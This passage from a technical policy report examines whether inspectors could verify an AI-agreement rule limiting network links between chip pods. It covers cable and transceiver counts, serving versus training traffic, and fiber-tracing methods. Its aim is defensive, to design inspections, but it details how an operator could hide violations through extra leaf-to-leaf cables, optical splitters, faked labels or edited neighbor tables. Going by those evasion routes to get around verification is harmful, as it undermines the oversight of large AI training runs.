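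Another odd line in the list gives 512 server-side transceivers for one version of the storage network, which is fewer than one for each of the 576 servers. NVIDIA's list for a hall of 256 servers also has 512, two per server, so somebody may have copied the number from there. NVIDIA warns customers that its figures are representative and that they must settle the numbers for the actual design. A declaration for inspection should therefore describe the hall as built, not simply repeat the supplier's reference list.

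### The same hall with isolated blocks

If the operator isolates the eight blocks from one another by removing the spines, all the leaf-to-spine cables go too, along with the 4,608 transceivers at their ends. The servers stay connected to the leaves. The table compares this with two layouts that use smaller pods, one with 128 chips per pod, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and one with 72, as in Lucid Computing's design. Both layouts are calculations for this hall, not published designs, and they assume that all the ports of a pod's servers connect to one switch.

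| | As designed | 8 blocks of 576 chips | 36 pods of 128 chips | 64 pods of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf switches | 64 | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| Spine switches | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server-to-leaf cables | 4,608 | 4,608 | 4,608 | 4,608 |
| Leaf-to-spine cables | 4,608 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transceivers | 11,520 | 6,912 | 6,912 | 6,912 |
| Transceivers per chip | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty leaf ports | 0 | 4,608 | 576 | 4,608 |

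An inspector could easily tell from the totals whether the hall still had its full set of spine connections, but not how large the pods were. Eight blocks of 576 chips use the same number of every part as 64 pods of 72 chips. Only the routing of the server cables differs. A server's eight cables go to eight different leaves in the larger blocks and to a single leaf in the smaller pods, so an inspector has to trace cables to see which layout is in place.

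A block of 576 chips is four and a half times as big as the 128-chip pod, and DeepSeek's result suggests that the block would lose little or no training speed without its spine switches.

Meta trained Llama on up to 16,384 H100 chips, 28 times as many as one block has. At the same speed per chip, a run that took three months on all of those chips would take a single block about seven years. B300 chips are a few times faster than the H100, which might cut this to between one and three years. A model that needed a tenth of the computing could be ready in a few months. Blocks of this size might be acceptable under an agreement meant to stop only the largest training runs, but they would be too large for one meant to stop the training of models somewhat smaller than Llama.

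Removing the spines also leaves the other networks in place. In the Ethernet version of the storage network, 1,152 cables connect the servers to their leaves at 400 Gb/s each. NVIDIA lists 1,120 cables from the storage network's leaves to its spines. Of those, 256 serve the storage equipment and 864 serve the servers' side, which matches the ratio of about 4:3 that NVIDIA gives for server connections to upward connections. Each block's share of the 864 is 108 cables, which can carry 5,400 GB per second, about 40 times the gradient traffic in the Llama example. The operator would have to cut or throttle these cables too.

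The empty leaf ports are another weakness, because an operator can join two blocks without a spine by running a cable directly from a leaf in one block to a leaf in another. In the Llama example, two cables at 800 Gb/s could carry one pod's gradient traffic, and they would need only one twin-port transceiver at each end. In a hall with 4,608 legitimate cables, two more would hardly change the total. A layout with 36 switches leaves far fewer empty ports to seal or check.

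### GB300 racks with one plane or two

The expected numbers are different for halls of GB300 NVL72 racks. Cisco gives counts for two versions of a 16-rack cluster with 1,152 chips. In the single-plane version, each chip uses one 400 Gb/s connection. In the dual-plane version, each chip uses two, each going to a separate network.

| Design | Chips | Leaf and higher switches | Speed per chip | Cables per chip | Transceivers per chip | Largest block without spines |
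|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, InfiniBand | 4,608 | 64 + 36 | 800 Gb/s | 2 | 2.5 | 576 chips |
| B300, Ethernet, dual-plane | 1,024 | 32 + 16 | 800 Gb/s | 4 | 4 | 256 chips |
| GB300, single-plane | 1,152 | 32 + 9 | 400 Gb/s | 2 | 2.5 | 144 chips |
| GB300, dual-plane | 1,152 | 64 + 18 | 800 Gb/s | 4 | 4 | 144 chips |
| GB300, dual-plane | 4,608 | 256 + 72 | 800 Gb/s | 4 | 4 | 144 chips |
| GB300, dual-plane, three layers | 9,216 | 512 + 384 + 144 | 800 Gb/s | 6 | 6 | 144 chips |

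(InfiniBand and Ethernet are the two main networking standards in AI clusters.)

These ratios follow from the wiring. In the dual-plane GB300 design, each chip has one transceiver at the server, with two fiber cables attached. Those cables fill one twin-port transceiver at the leaf. Two more cables run from leaf to spine, and their four ends fill two more transceivers, bringing the total to four cables and four transceivers per chip. A third layer adds another two of each.

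A hall of 4,608 GB300 chips has 18,432 transceivers, while a B300 hall of the same size has 11,520. The number of transceivers per chip also depends on the type of network. NVIDIA's *Major Components* for an Ethernet cluster of 2,048 B300 chips lists 8,192 transceivers, or four per chip, while the InfiniBand version needs 2.5. A ratio of 2.5 can also correspond to 800 Gb/s per chip in one design and 400 Gb/s in another. An inspector therefore has to start from the declared layout to work out how many transceivers to expect.

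A single-plane hall is also easy to upgrade. Each server transceiver already has two fiber sockets, one of them unused, and NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* presents this as a convenient way to move between the two versions. The operator would need more switches, cables and switch transceivers but would not have to change the server transceivers. In the 1,152-chip cluster, an inspector should see 1,152 empty sockets on the servers, and the operator would need to explain any fiber in one of them.

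If a pod rule treats each rack as a pod, as Lucid Computing suggests, the expected equipment count for the scale-out network is zero. In a 64-rack hall, this would mean removing all 328 switches, 18,432 cables and 18,432 transceivers from that network, but the 72 chips in each rack would still have their copper links.

Removing only the spines would leave groups of two racks, because Cisco connects each pair of racks to its own set of leaves. Each group would have 144 chips, close to the suggested 128. The cluster would keep all 256 leaves and have 9,216 cables and 9,216 transceivers, or two of each per chip. Each leaf has 128 ports at 400 Gb/s but uses only 36 for servers and 36 for spines. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* explains that a leaf could serve three racks, but that NVIDIA limits it to two to suit the racks' software. An operator could therefore enlarge a group to 216 chips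 without buying a switch.

Reference designs sometimes disagree on the number of spines. For a dual-plane cluster of 288 GB300 chips, Cisco's table gives six spines (three per plane), while its text and NVIDIA's table give eight (four per plane). Both numbers work, because each leaf can divide its 36 upward cables evenly among three or four spines. The number of cables is the same either way, so it is a better check than the number of spines.

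### Why a real hall will not match exactly

The parties first have to agree on which networks the count includes. Cisco's full parts list for the dual-plane cluster of 1,152 chips has 6,416 optical transceivers, or about 5.6 per chip, including those for the storage and management networks. The compute network alone has four per chip. Cable counts can be ambiguous too. In NVIDIA's 4,608-chip hall, one of the management networks has 1,176 transceivers on servers and control computers but only 589 cables to the leaf switches, probably because each is a splitter cable serving two ports.

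Building a network with room for growth raises the ratios. NVIDIA advises customers who install only part of a block to build the network for the whole block, including the leaf-to-spine cables, and to leave the unused part in place. A B300 block with 36 of its 72 servers would have 288 cables to servers and 576 to spines. That comes to 3.5 transceivers per chip, the same as in a full three-layer network of the same parts. Cisco tells customers who expect to grow beyond 64 racks to build three layers from the start. So a high ratio may mean that the operator plans to expand, or that some chips are missing from the declaration.

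Spares add to the number of parts, but none of the reference designs gives a standard allowance for them, so the declaration would have to state one. If the operator of the 4,608-chip hall kept spare transceivers equal to 2% of those installed, it would have about 230 spares, and a fast link between two blocks needs only two. Inspectors should count spares separately, by serial number, and leave them out of the expected ratio. They may also find that some installed links have failed. Araujo and colleagues give failed links between switches a low priority for repair because their network routes around them.

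Oversubscription lowers the ratios, and it is the biggest problem for a pod rule. An oversubscribed layer has less capacity going up than coming from below. Operators choose this to save money because they expect that not every server will need full speed across the hall at once. Meta's cluster for Llama had blocks of 3,072 chips with full capacity inside, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a ratio of 1:7 for the layer above. If the cables at both layers ran at the same speed, each block would have about 440 cables going up instead of 3,072. Meta still trained its 405-billion-parameter model across several of these blocks.

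DeepSeek divided its earlier Fire-Flyer cluster even more simply, connecting about 10,000 chips through two fat-trees with a limited number of links between them. By the formulas, a full two-layer network of 40-port switches has 800 endpoints and 60 switches, so two such networks have 120 switches. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) gives a total of 122, compared with 200 for a three-layer design. DeepSeek found that jobs using the entire cluster still ran efficiently.

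A hall can therefore have very few cables between its blocks and still be a training cluster. If NVIDIA's 4,608-chip hall had Meta's ratio between leaves and spines, it would have about 660 leaf-to-spine cables and 1.64 transceivers per chip. If its blocks were isolated, it would have 1.5 transceivers per chip. An allowance for spares and growth could easily cover that difference, so an inspector cannot rely on a ratio for the whole hall and needs to count the cables leaving each block separately. Where the rule bans such cables, the expected number is zero, regardless of spares or planned growth.

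## Can the cabling of a serving cluster be told from that of a training cluster?

The pod rule assumes that an operator can serve users without fast links between pods. If so, a serving hall could connect its pods with a few slow cables instead of the thousands of fast ones found in a training hall. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the assumption for simple serving but weakens it for the methods that large operators now use.

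### A test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the difference in July 2026. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, connected by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Software on each server recorded how much data crossed the link.

To represent forbidden training, they fine-tuned two small language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, by training existing models further. They spread each model over all four chips, so at every step the servers had to fetch parameters from each other and then combine their gradients. To represent permitted use, they ran a language model with 70 billion parameters, an image generator and a video generator. They also repeated the 8-billion-parameter training run with DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, in which each server trains alone for many steps, here 500, before the servers average their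 accumulated changes.

| Activity | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s, sustained |
| Low-communication training | bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text inference | about 10 KB/s |

Text inference used at least 200,000 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. Video generation used less bandwidth than image generation because each video takes much more computation, which leaves longer pauses between transfers.

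DiLoCo cut the total data sent from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Its bursts still far exceeded the text traffic and triggered an alarm set at 1 MB/s. A hard cap of 1 MB/s would have slowed the DiLoCo run less than its peak rate suggests. Sending 10 TB at 2 GB/s takes about 83 minutes. If the DiLoCo run took about as long, it averaged only 20 MB/s, so the cap would have slowed it about 20-fold, compared with at least 2,000-fold for ordinary training.

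The test is weak evidence about real data centers, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. They used four chips without the fast internal links of production servers, and their models were small. The language model that answered questions ran on a single server, so only requests and replies crossed the link. The test therefore could not show what happens when one model spans several servers, which is how large operators serve their biggest models.

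Image generation could also be a problem at scale. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 128-chip pod would reach peaks of about 22 MB/s. That is more than the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart assumed for low-communication training.

The same 100 Gb/s connection carried every workload, and ordinary training used only about a quarter of its capacity. A person inspecting the cable could not have told the workloads apart, although the software could.

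### How far low-communication training has come

The 13.1 MB/s figure assumes that updates are 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, and Scher and Thiergart based these two factors on separate experiments. In the original DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues roughly matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model while averaging only once every 500 steps. Jaghouar and colleagues later used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and found slightly worse results when averaging every 125 steps and a larger loss at 500. The factor for smaller updates comes from Wang and colleagues, who compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but in fine-tuning rather than in training from scratch. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two factors and describe the adjustment as a large source of error.

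Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, 2025) improves on the original method by averaging one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, and by sending the changes at lower precision. This would turn the tall bursts in the Azure test into a lower, steadier flow, so an operator could use slower ports. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that well-tuned DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew, the opposite of what the 1.1-billion-parameter result suggested.

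Four papers from 2026 continue this research. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* covers clusters of mixed hardware, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* covers runs that must survive equipment failures. *LACCO* combines local accumulation with background communication. *A Link Budget for Learning* considers the long-distance fiber needed to train across several data centers.

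It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B with only 13.1 MB/s per pod. An inspector should still plan for the possibility, since a government planning to cheat would have no reason to publish its methods.

Pipeline parallelism has also worked over slow links. Scher and Thiergart cite Ryabinin and colleagues, who efficiently trained models of about a billion parameters with 500 Mb/s between groups of chips, half the capacity of an ordinary 1 Gb/s cable.

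### Serving one model across many servers

It has also become less safe to assume that inference needs little bandwidth, because large operators now often split each request into two stages that run on different servers. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in what is known as the key-value cache. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, using the cache instead of rereading the prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and decode mostly needs fast memory, so each stage runs more efficiently on its own group of chips. The prefill servers must then send the cache over the network to the decode servers.

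*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes this split as the dominant way to serve large models. The vLLM project (2025), which develops widely used serving software, considered DeepSeek's version state of the art in December 2025.

A cache is far larger than the text it represents. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, whereas the token itself takes about two bytes. If a pod of 128 H100s ran only prefill for Llama, at the 40,000 tokens per second in the earlier example, and sent every cache to another pod, it would send about 21 GB per second. Gradient exchange needs 131 GB per second, so the gap between inference and training would shrink from more than a millionfold to about sixfold.

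For some newer models, the gap between serving and training traffic almost disappears. The Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers measured how fast a server with eight H200 chips produced caches from prompts of 32,000 tokens. With MiniMax-M2.5, the rate was about 60 Gb/s, or about 120 GB per second for 128 chips, which is nearly the same as Llama's gradient traffic. The four "hybrid" models they tested, in which only some of the layers keep a cache that grows with the prompt, produced only 2.6 to 8.3 Gb/s per server, or about 5 to 17 GB per second for 128 chips.

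Even a hybrid model's caches would be too large to send across a strictly limited boundary. For Moonshot's internal trillion-parameter model, one 32,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 735 MB. At 1 Mb/s, sending that cache would take 98 minutes, while sending the prompt's tokens would take about half a second.

Splitting one copy of a model across many servers creates even more traffic. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek puts the experts on different chips, so a token's intermediate results cross the network and return in layer after layer. According to DeepSeek's 2025 overview of its serving system, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a prefill unit has four servers and a decode unit has 18, or 32 and 144 chips at eight chips per server.

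The published figures allow a rough estimate of the traffic inside a decode unit. In each layer, a token is sent to nine experts as about 7,000 values, at one byte per value on the way out and two on the way back. That adds up to about 11.5 MB per token over 61 layers. Each decode server generates about 14,800 tokens per second, so it would handle about 170 GB per second, although some of this traffic stays inside the server. One server therefore needs more bandwidth for its experts than a whole 128-chip pod needs to exchange gradients in the Llama example.

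Faster links also speed up answers. DeepSeek calculates that with one 400 Gb/s connection per chip, data transfers between chips alone would limit an answer to 67 tokens per second. With the copper links of an NVL72 rack, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second.

The pod rule can accommodate all of this if each pod is large enough to hold both stages. DeepSeek's 144-chip decode unit would not fit in a pod of 72 or 128 chips, but more recent decode groups are smaller. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a 16-chip decode arrangement for quick replies and a 32-chip one for high volume. Cankaya expects more kinds of traffic to stay inside copper racks as the racks grow. A 72-chip rack could then hold both a prefill group and a decode group, and only users' requests and the model's answers would cross its boundary.

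The operator would lose some flexibility. It could not send a long prompt to an idle prefill group in another pod, or fetch a saved cache from elsewhere in the hall when a user returned to an old conversation. The size of this loss is unclear. *Prefill-as-a-Service* provides the nearest figure, estimating that sending long prompts to a separate cluster of more suitable chips would raise throughput by about 15% at equal cost.

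Caches move mainly in one direction, from prefill to decode, so the parties could allow fast one-way links between pods. They would have to make sure the links never formed a loop, because pods can average their gradients by passing data one way around a ring.

### How few links a violation needs

The table converts these rates into cables for a pod of 128 chips. The rates are for each direction that the traffic uses.

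| Traffic crossing the pod boundary | Rate | Cables needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens (Llama) | 85 KB/s | one at 1 Gb/s, less than 0.1% full |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | one at 1 Gb/s, about 10% full |
| Caches from the most economical hybrid model | 5.2 GB/s | one at 100 Gb/s, about 40% full |
| Caches from MiniMax-M2.5 | 120 GB/s | three at 400 Gb/s |
| Ordinary training (Llama) | 131 GB/s | three at 400 Gb/s |

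Serving text needs the same cabling as low-communication training, and cache transfers can need the same cabling as ordinary training. An inspector could not tell serving from training by the number or speed of the cables.

But a large training run would need links among many pods. Meta trained Llama on up to 128 times as many chips as one pod has, so a run that took Meta three months would take a single pod about 32 years. An operator would need 32 pods to finish it in one year.

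These pods would not need a switch. The operator could arrange them in a ring, with cables from each pod to its two neighbors, and pass partial sums around the ring in both directions. Each connection between neighbors would carry 131 GB per second each way, which takes three cables at 400 Gb/s, or 96 for the whole ring. If the operator kept Meta's batch size, each pod would process four times as much data between exchanges and need a quarter of the bandwidth, so one cable per connection, or 32 in all, would be enough. A low-communication run would need 32 cables at 1 Gb/s.

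With one network port per chip, the same pods would have 4,096 legitimate cables from servers to leaf switches, so the forbidden cables would add between 0.8% and 2.3% to that number.

### Google's separate chips for training and serving

Google designs its own AI chips, so its networks show what a company builds when it can tailor hardware to each job. In 2026 it introduced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, one mainly for training and one mainly for serving, and their networks differ.

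*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the training version, TPU 8t, as a torus of up to 9,600 chips, a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connects to its nearest neighbors and the edges wrap around. This suits training, in which chips exchange much of their data with neighbors. The serving version, TPU 8i, uses the Boardfly layout, in which copper cables join eight boards of four chips into a group and optical circuit switches connect up to 36 groups. Boardfly shortens the longest route across 1,024 chips from 16 steps to seven, which helps mixture-of-experts models because they may need to send a token from any chip to any other.

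An inspector who knew Google's training and serving designs could probably tell them apart by their cabling, and certainly by their chips. That would show what Google designed the equipment for, but Google could still use it differently. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips "can run various workloads". Gupta and Mugazambi also recommend the serving version for post-training, which refines a model after its main training run. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the serving version supports several network layouts.

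Google's previous chip, Ironwood, has no such division. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) presents the same network as suitable for initial training, post-training and serving. Software sets the optical circuit switches to divide the network into sections of different sizes.

### Training that never leaves a pod

A limit on the network between pods does not prevent training inside a pod, and Google's pods contain thousands of chips. Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside a single TPU pod without using that network.

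The table estimates how long one of Google's largest pods would take to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It assumes the chips calculate at eight-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, and run at 40% of their peak speed. Google gives only four-bit speeds for the eighth generation, so the table assumes eight-bit calculations run half as fast.

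| Google pod | Chips | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 26 days |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 18 days |
| TPU 8i | 1,024 | 7 months |

Even the pod that Google designed mainly for serving could train a model of Llama's size in well under a year. An agreement would therefore have to define a pod as something much smaller than what the manufacturer calls one.

The rack is a natural place to divide an Ironwood pod, because only the short links are copper and the optical fiber links lead to the optical circuit switches that join the racks. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) lists 80 copper cables, 64 links on circuit boards and 96 optical fiber links for one rack of 64 chips. If the agreement treated each rack as a pod, the operator would have to disconnect all 96 fiber links, or 13,824 across the 144 racks of a full Google pod.

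Leaving even a few links connected would defeat the purpose. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the speed of each link as 200 GB per second counting both directions, or 100 GB per second each way. Two links could therefore carry the 131 GB per second each way from the Llama example.

Small pods have a weakness too, because some significant models need less computing than Llama. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the 272.8 billion tokens per day that DeepSeek reports for 2,048 chips, training would take about 54 days. A pod of 128 such chips would take 16 times as long, about 2.4 years. A pod of 128 chips three to four times as fast, with enough memory, could finish in seven to ten months. The run would need no forbidden cable, so an inspector who traced every link correctly would find no violation.

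### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favor the high-scoring ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe reinforcement learning as a large amount of inference with a small amount of traditional training. Gupta and Krishnan describe two jobs that often run at the same time, one generating attempts and the other updating the model. Reinforcement learning can use the same software as ordinary serving. For example, LMSYS (2026) describes an open-source system that both serves DeepSeek-V4 and trains it this way.

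A pod that generates attempts at training tasks has almost the same traffic as a pod that serves users, since both receive tasks and send out text. The main difference is that the training pod periodically needs an updated copy of the model. Under a 1 Gb/s limit, a model of Llama's size could arrive in less than two hours. Under a 1 Mb/s limit with a fast loading period every 48 hours, the pod would work with a model up to two days out of date. That would make learning less efficient, but it is unclear by how much.

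A device that lets data move quickly only into the pod would not prevent this either, because pods that generate attempts never have to send a model out. Only the chips that update the model do, and these could be in a single pod or in another building. If every new model had to pass through a trusted server first, an inspector would be more likely to notice the training, because frequent changes to the weights would need an explanation.

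The updates can also be much smaller than the model. LoRA, for example, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If the added parameters were a thousandth the size of Llama's weights, they would total 812 MB and take 1.8 hours to send over a 1 Mb/s link.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they warn that interconnect limits may not work against either. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. If writing that text came to take up most of the compute used for training, most of the work would be inference, which the limits would not slow.

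### Capacity and use

An inspector cannot tell from the wiring what a cluster is doing. In its 2025 overview, DeepSeek describes running inference on all its servers when demand is high and moving some of them to research and training at night. An inspector would find the same switches, transceivers and fibers at both times.

Cabling reveals capacity, the fastest rate at which one pod could exchange data with another. Low capacity is good evidence of compliance. If every connection out of a 128-chip pod passes through a genuine 1 Mb/s throttle, the pod cannot usefully join an ordinary large training run, whatever software it uses. High capacity is much weaker evidence of a violation, because an operator that serves a very large model has good commercial reasons to install the same fast links as one that trains. An agreement that relied on cabling would therefore have to treat the presence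 of a forbidden link as a violation, even if the operator had never used it for training.

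## How would inspectors count and trace the network on a walkthrough?

A rule that forbids certain links is only useful if inspectors can find those links among thousands of permitted ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists things inspectors could check in a data center, including chip identifiers, activity logs and records of training runs. The list does not mention cables.

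Inspectors checking the cables could draw on ordinary network practice and older inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons take an initial tour of a chemical plant, make a detailed plan, inspect the plant and review its records. A cabling visit could follow much the same order, except that the inspectors would need to study most of the records before they arrived.

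### Before the visit

The operator would send its declaration first, and most of the contents should already exist. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* has builders prepare a spreadsheet of point-to-point connections and a file describing the network's layout. Meta's *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026) describes software that designs a site's fiber down to every cable, connector, port and strand, then produces the parts order and the installation instructions for each rack. A large operator that claimed to have no such records would be hard to believe.

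However, a design can differ from what is in the building. Meta traces every light path from end to end, but only in its software model, which cannot yet handle sites where existing fiber limits the design. Drawing on their experience at Google, Mogul and Wilkes (2023) warn in *Physical Deployability Matters* that existing data is often incomplete or wrong, even about where a rack stands. Inspectors should therefore ask for as-built drawings, which show what the builders installed.

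For each cable, a useful declaration would give the device and port at both ends, any patch-panel sockets in between, the cable type and the transceivers' serial numbers. It would also list spares, failed links and installed but unused fiber. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a standard format in which every change to the cabling carries a digital signature and goes into a permanent log. An inspector could use the log to see what had changed since the last visit. The signature would help show who made an entry and that nobody had altered it, but it would not prove that the entry matched the actual cabling.

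Inspectors can test the declaration before they travel. They can check the port arithmetic and run a short program that follows the declared cables from switch to switch and sorts the equipment into connected groups. No group should extend beyond one pod, except through the permitted slow connections.

A mistake at the AI company Imbue shows why this is worth doing. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes setting up a cluster of 4,088 H100 chips with 320 switches and more than 12,000 connections. The network's management software could not find the switches, even though they were powered on and wired in, because an error in the wiring list had divided the top layer into eight separate networks. Checking each cable against that list would not have revealed the problem, because the list was wrong. In a hall with a pod rule, the opposite error could join pods that both parties believed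 were separate.

Inspectors would next mark the pod boundaries on the floor plan. This is easiest if each pod occupies neighboring racks, with a gap around it and a single tray for all cables that leave it. The parties could write this layout into the agreement. If several pods shared a row of racks and the trays above it, inspectors would have to trace many more cables to find the ones that crossed a boundary.

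Finally, the inspectors choose which cables to trace. They should choose after the operator has submitted the declaration and keep the choice to themselves until they are in the hall. Otherwise the operator would know which cables had to be correct.

### In the hall

Inspectors would start with the racks and switches. They would compare every rack with the floor plan and look inside each one, including those the operator has declared as storage or empty, since a switch can be installed almost anywhere. At each switch, they would record the model and which ports are occupied or empty.

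Inspectors would then walk the cable trays and the space under any raised floor, paying most attention to where cables cross a pod boundary. An unexpected cable there may be an old one left in place. Mogul and Wilkes explain that Google seldom removes old cables when it adds new ones, because workers might pull out the wrong cable or damage something nearby, so it leaves room in the trays for several generations of cable. Inspectors therefore have to find both ends of any cable that crosses a boundary and confirm that a supposedly disused one is unplugged at each end.

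According to ICT Today (2026), suppliers can bundle, label and color-code a pod's cables before they reach the site. If every bundle should contain the same number of cables, an inspector can count the cables at the ends, where they fan out. But an extra cable in the middle of a thick bundle would be very hard to see.

At the patch panels, a single cable may carry strands from several links. Meta gives the example of a 24-strand cable that mixes strands from a dozen links. Some of Meta's cables also change the order of the strands from one end to the other, so an inspector who knows where a cable goes still may not know which ports it connects.

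Amazon has taken this further with a passive device called a ShuffleBox, described in *RNG* (Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The box has 32 sockets facing the switches, each with four pairs of fibers, and it sends those four pairs to four different sockets on the other side. One cable from a switch can therefore lead to four other switches. Amazon now uses the design for most of its workloads but has left large-scale AI training for future study. An inspector who found a similar box at a pod boundary would need to test every pair of fibers separately.

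After inspecting the panels, the inspectors would trace the selected cables to both ends. Tracing a cable and reading a transceiver's memory with a portable reader both interrupt the link, so it makes sense to do them at the same time. They would then count the spare transceivers, cables and switches in the storerooms and check their serial numbers against the declaration.

For each discrepancy, the inspectors would record what was declared, what they found, which ports were involved and how the operator explained it. They should leave the equipment as it was until both sides have signed the record. Many discrepancies will have ordinary explanations. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that a "non-negligible portion" of the cables in a new AI cluster malfunction, and that operators disable the faulty links to protect performance. But a disabled link across a pod boundary is still physically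 connected, so the operator could switch it back on after the visit.

### Ways to trace a fiber

Reading labels is the quickest method. TIA-606, a US standard for managing building cabling, calls for each end of a cable to carry an identifier that matches an entry in the records. An inspector reads the label at one end, walks to the socket named in the declaration and looks for the matching label. This can expose careless records, but labels are easy to fake, so it can't expose a deliberately hidden link.

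Inspectors can trace a cable more reliably by briefly disconnecting it. One inspector goes to each end. The inspector at the far end unplugs the cable and holds it to a light meter, which should detect infrared light from the transceiver at the near end. When the other inspector unplugs the near end, the meter should stop detecting light. Watching the indicator lamp on the far port would be faster but less reliable, because the operator's software controls the lamp.

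To trace a cable with visible light, inspectors unplug both ends, shine a red laser into one and look for it at the other. This method doesn't rely on any of the operator's equipment. Inspectors need to test every fiber in the cable, because a splitter cable could send some fibers to the declared port and the rest elsewhere. They also need to confirm that both ends are disconnected before looking, because the infrared light in a live fiber is invisible and can be dangerous to the eye.

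A fiber could still have a second destination even if the red light appears at the declared port. An optical splitter could send part of the light down another fiber, or a filter could send infrared light one way and red light another. A test at the wavelength the link uses would catch the filter. Careful measurement of lost light could reveal the splitter, since diverting half the light adds a loss of about 3 decibels.

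A reflectometer helps find hidden joints like these. It sends pulses of infrared light into one end of a fiber and times the reflections, which gives the fiber's length and the positions of its connectors and losses. It cannot identify the port at the far end, because a 40-meter fiber gives much the same reading wherever it leads. It also has trouble distinguishing connectors that are very close together, as they often are near patch panels.

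| Method | Assumed time for two inspectors | Disruption | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 minute | none | the labels agree with the declaration |
| Brief disconnection with a light meter | 5 minutes | one link down for a few minutes | light from one port reaches the other |
| Visible light | 10 minutes | one link down throughout | each tested fiber joins the two declared points |
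| Reflectometer | 10 minutes | one link down throughout | the fiber's length, joints and losses |

The times are assumptions, since nobody appears to have published inspection timings. They include walking between the ends of a cable and recording the result. Inspectors can usually follow short copper cables within a rack by hand.

Unplugging a cable interrupts traffic and can expose the end of the fiber to dust, which can cause errors. Imbue had to have staff clean and reseat many troublesome connections. An operator would probably insist that its own technicians handle the cables and would want to move traffic off a link first. Knowing which cable will be unplugged would also give the operator a chance to change something, so an inspector should already be standing at each end when the team names the cable.

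### Neighbor tables as a cross-check

Switches can list their own connections in minutes. On Ethernet networks, devices commonly use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each device regularly sends its name and port number down every active cable, and the device at the other end stores them in a neighbor table. On InfiniBand networks, management software starts at one point and queries every device it can reach.

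Network builders already compare these lists with their plans. Blach, Besta and colleagues built a cluster with 50 switches and 200 servers and wrote programs to check its cabling (*A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network*, 2023). The programs compare the planned connections with the output of an InfiniBand discovery command to find wrong, missing and broken links. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* describes a similar tool that checks whether each device has the expected neighbors. NVIDIA calls it experimental and restricts it to test and pilot use.

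An inspector could use such a comparison to decide where to look. If the operator's own table contains a link that the declaration omits, that link needs an explanation. A match between the two is much weaker evidence, because the operator controls the switches and the software and could remove a line from the table. The table will also omit ports that are off during the visit and passive equipment such as patch panels and splitters.

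As the Imbue case also suggests, discovery on an InfiniBand network finds only what is connected to the starting point, so the list would omit a second network with its own switches even if nobody had tampered with the software. Inspectors could find those switches by looking in the racks.

Inspectors can also test the table against the cabling in the hall by picking a cable without warning, having someone unplug it and checking that the right line disappears from the table. Repeating this with a few dozen cables would show that the table responds to real changes, but not that it is complete, since an operator could display every link correctly except the few it wanted to hide.

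Some patch panels contain electronics that monitor which sockets are in use. Mogul and Wilkes note that these panels cost more than passive ones and may have software bugs. For an inspector, the monitored panels have the same weakness as a neighbor table unless the parties control them jointly.

### Miswiring in ordinary data centers

Inspectors will find honest cabling mistakes, but few error rates have been published. Bernardi and colleagues report a miscabling rate below 1.5% in Amazon's network, despite concerns that its partly random layout, which gives technicians no visible pattern to follow, would cause many errors. An AI cluster with a more regular layout might have a lower rate, although the speed at which AI clusters are built could raise it.

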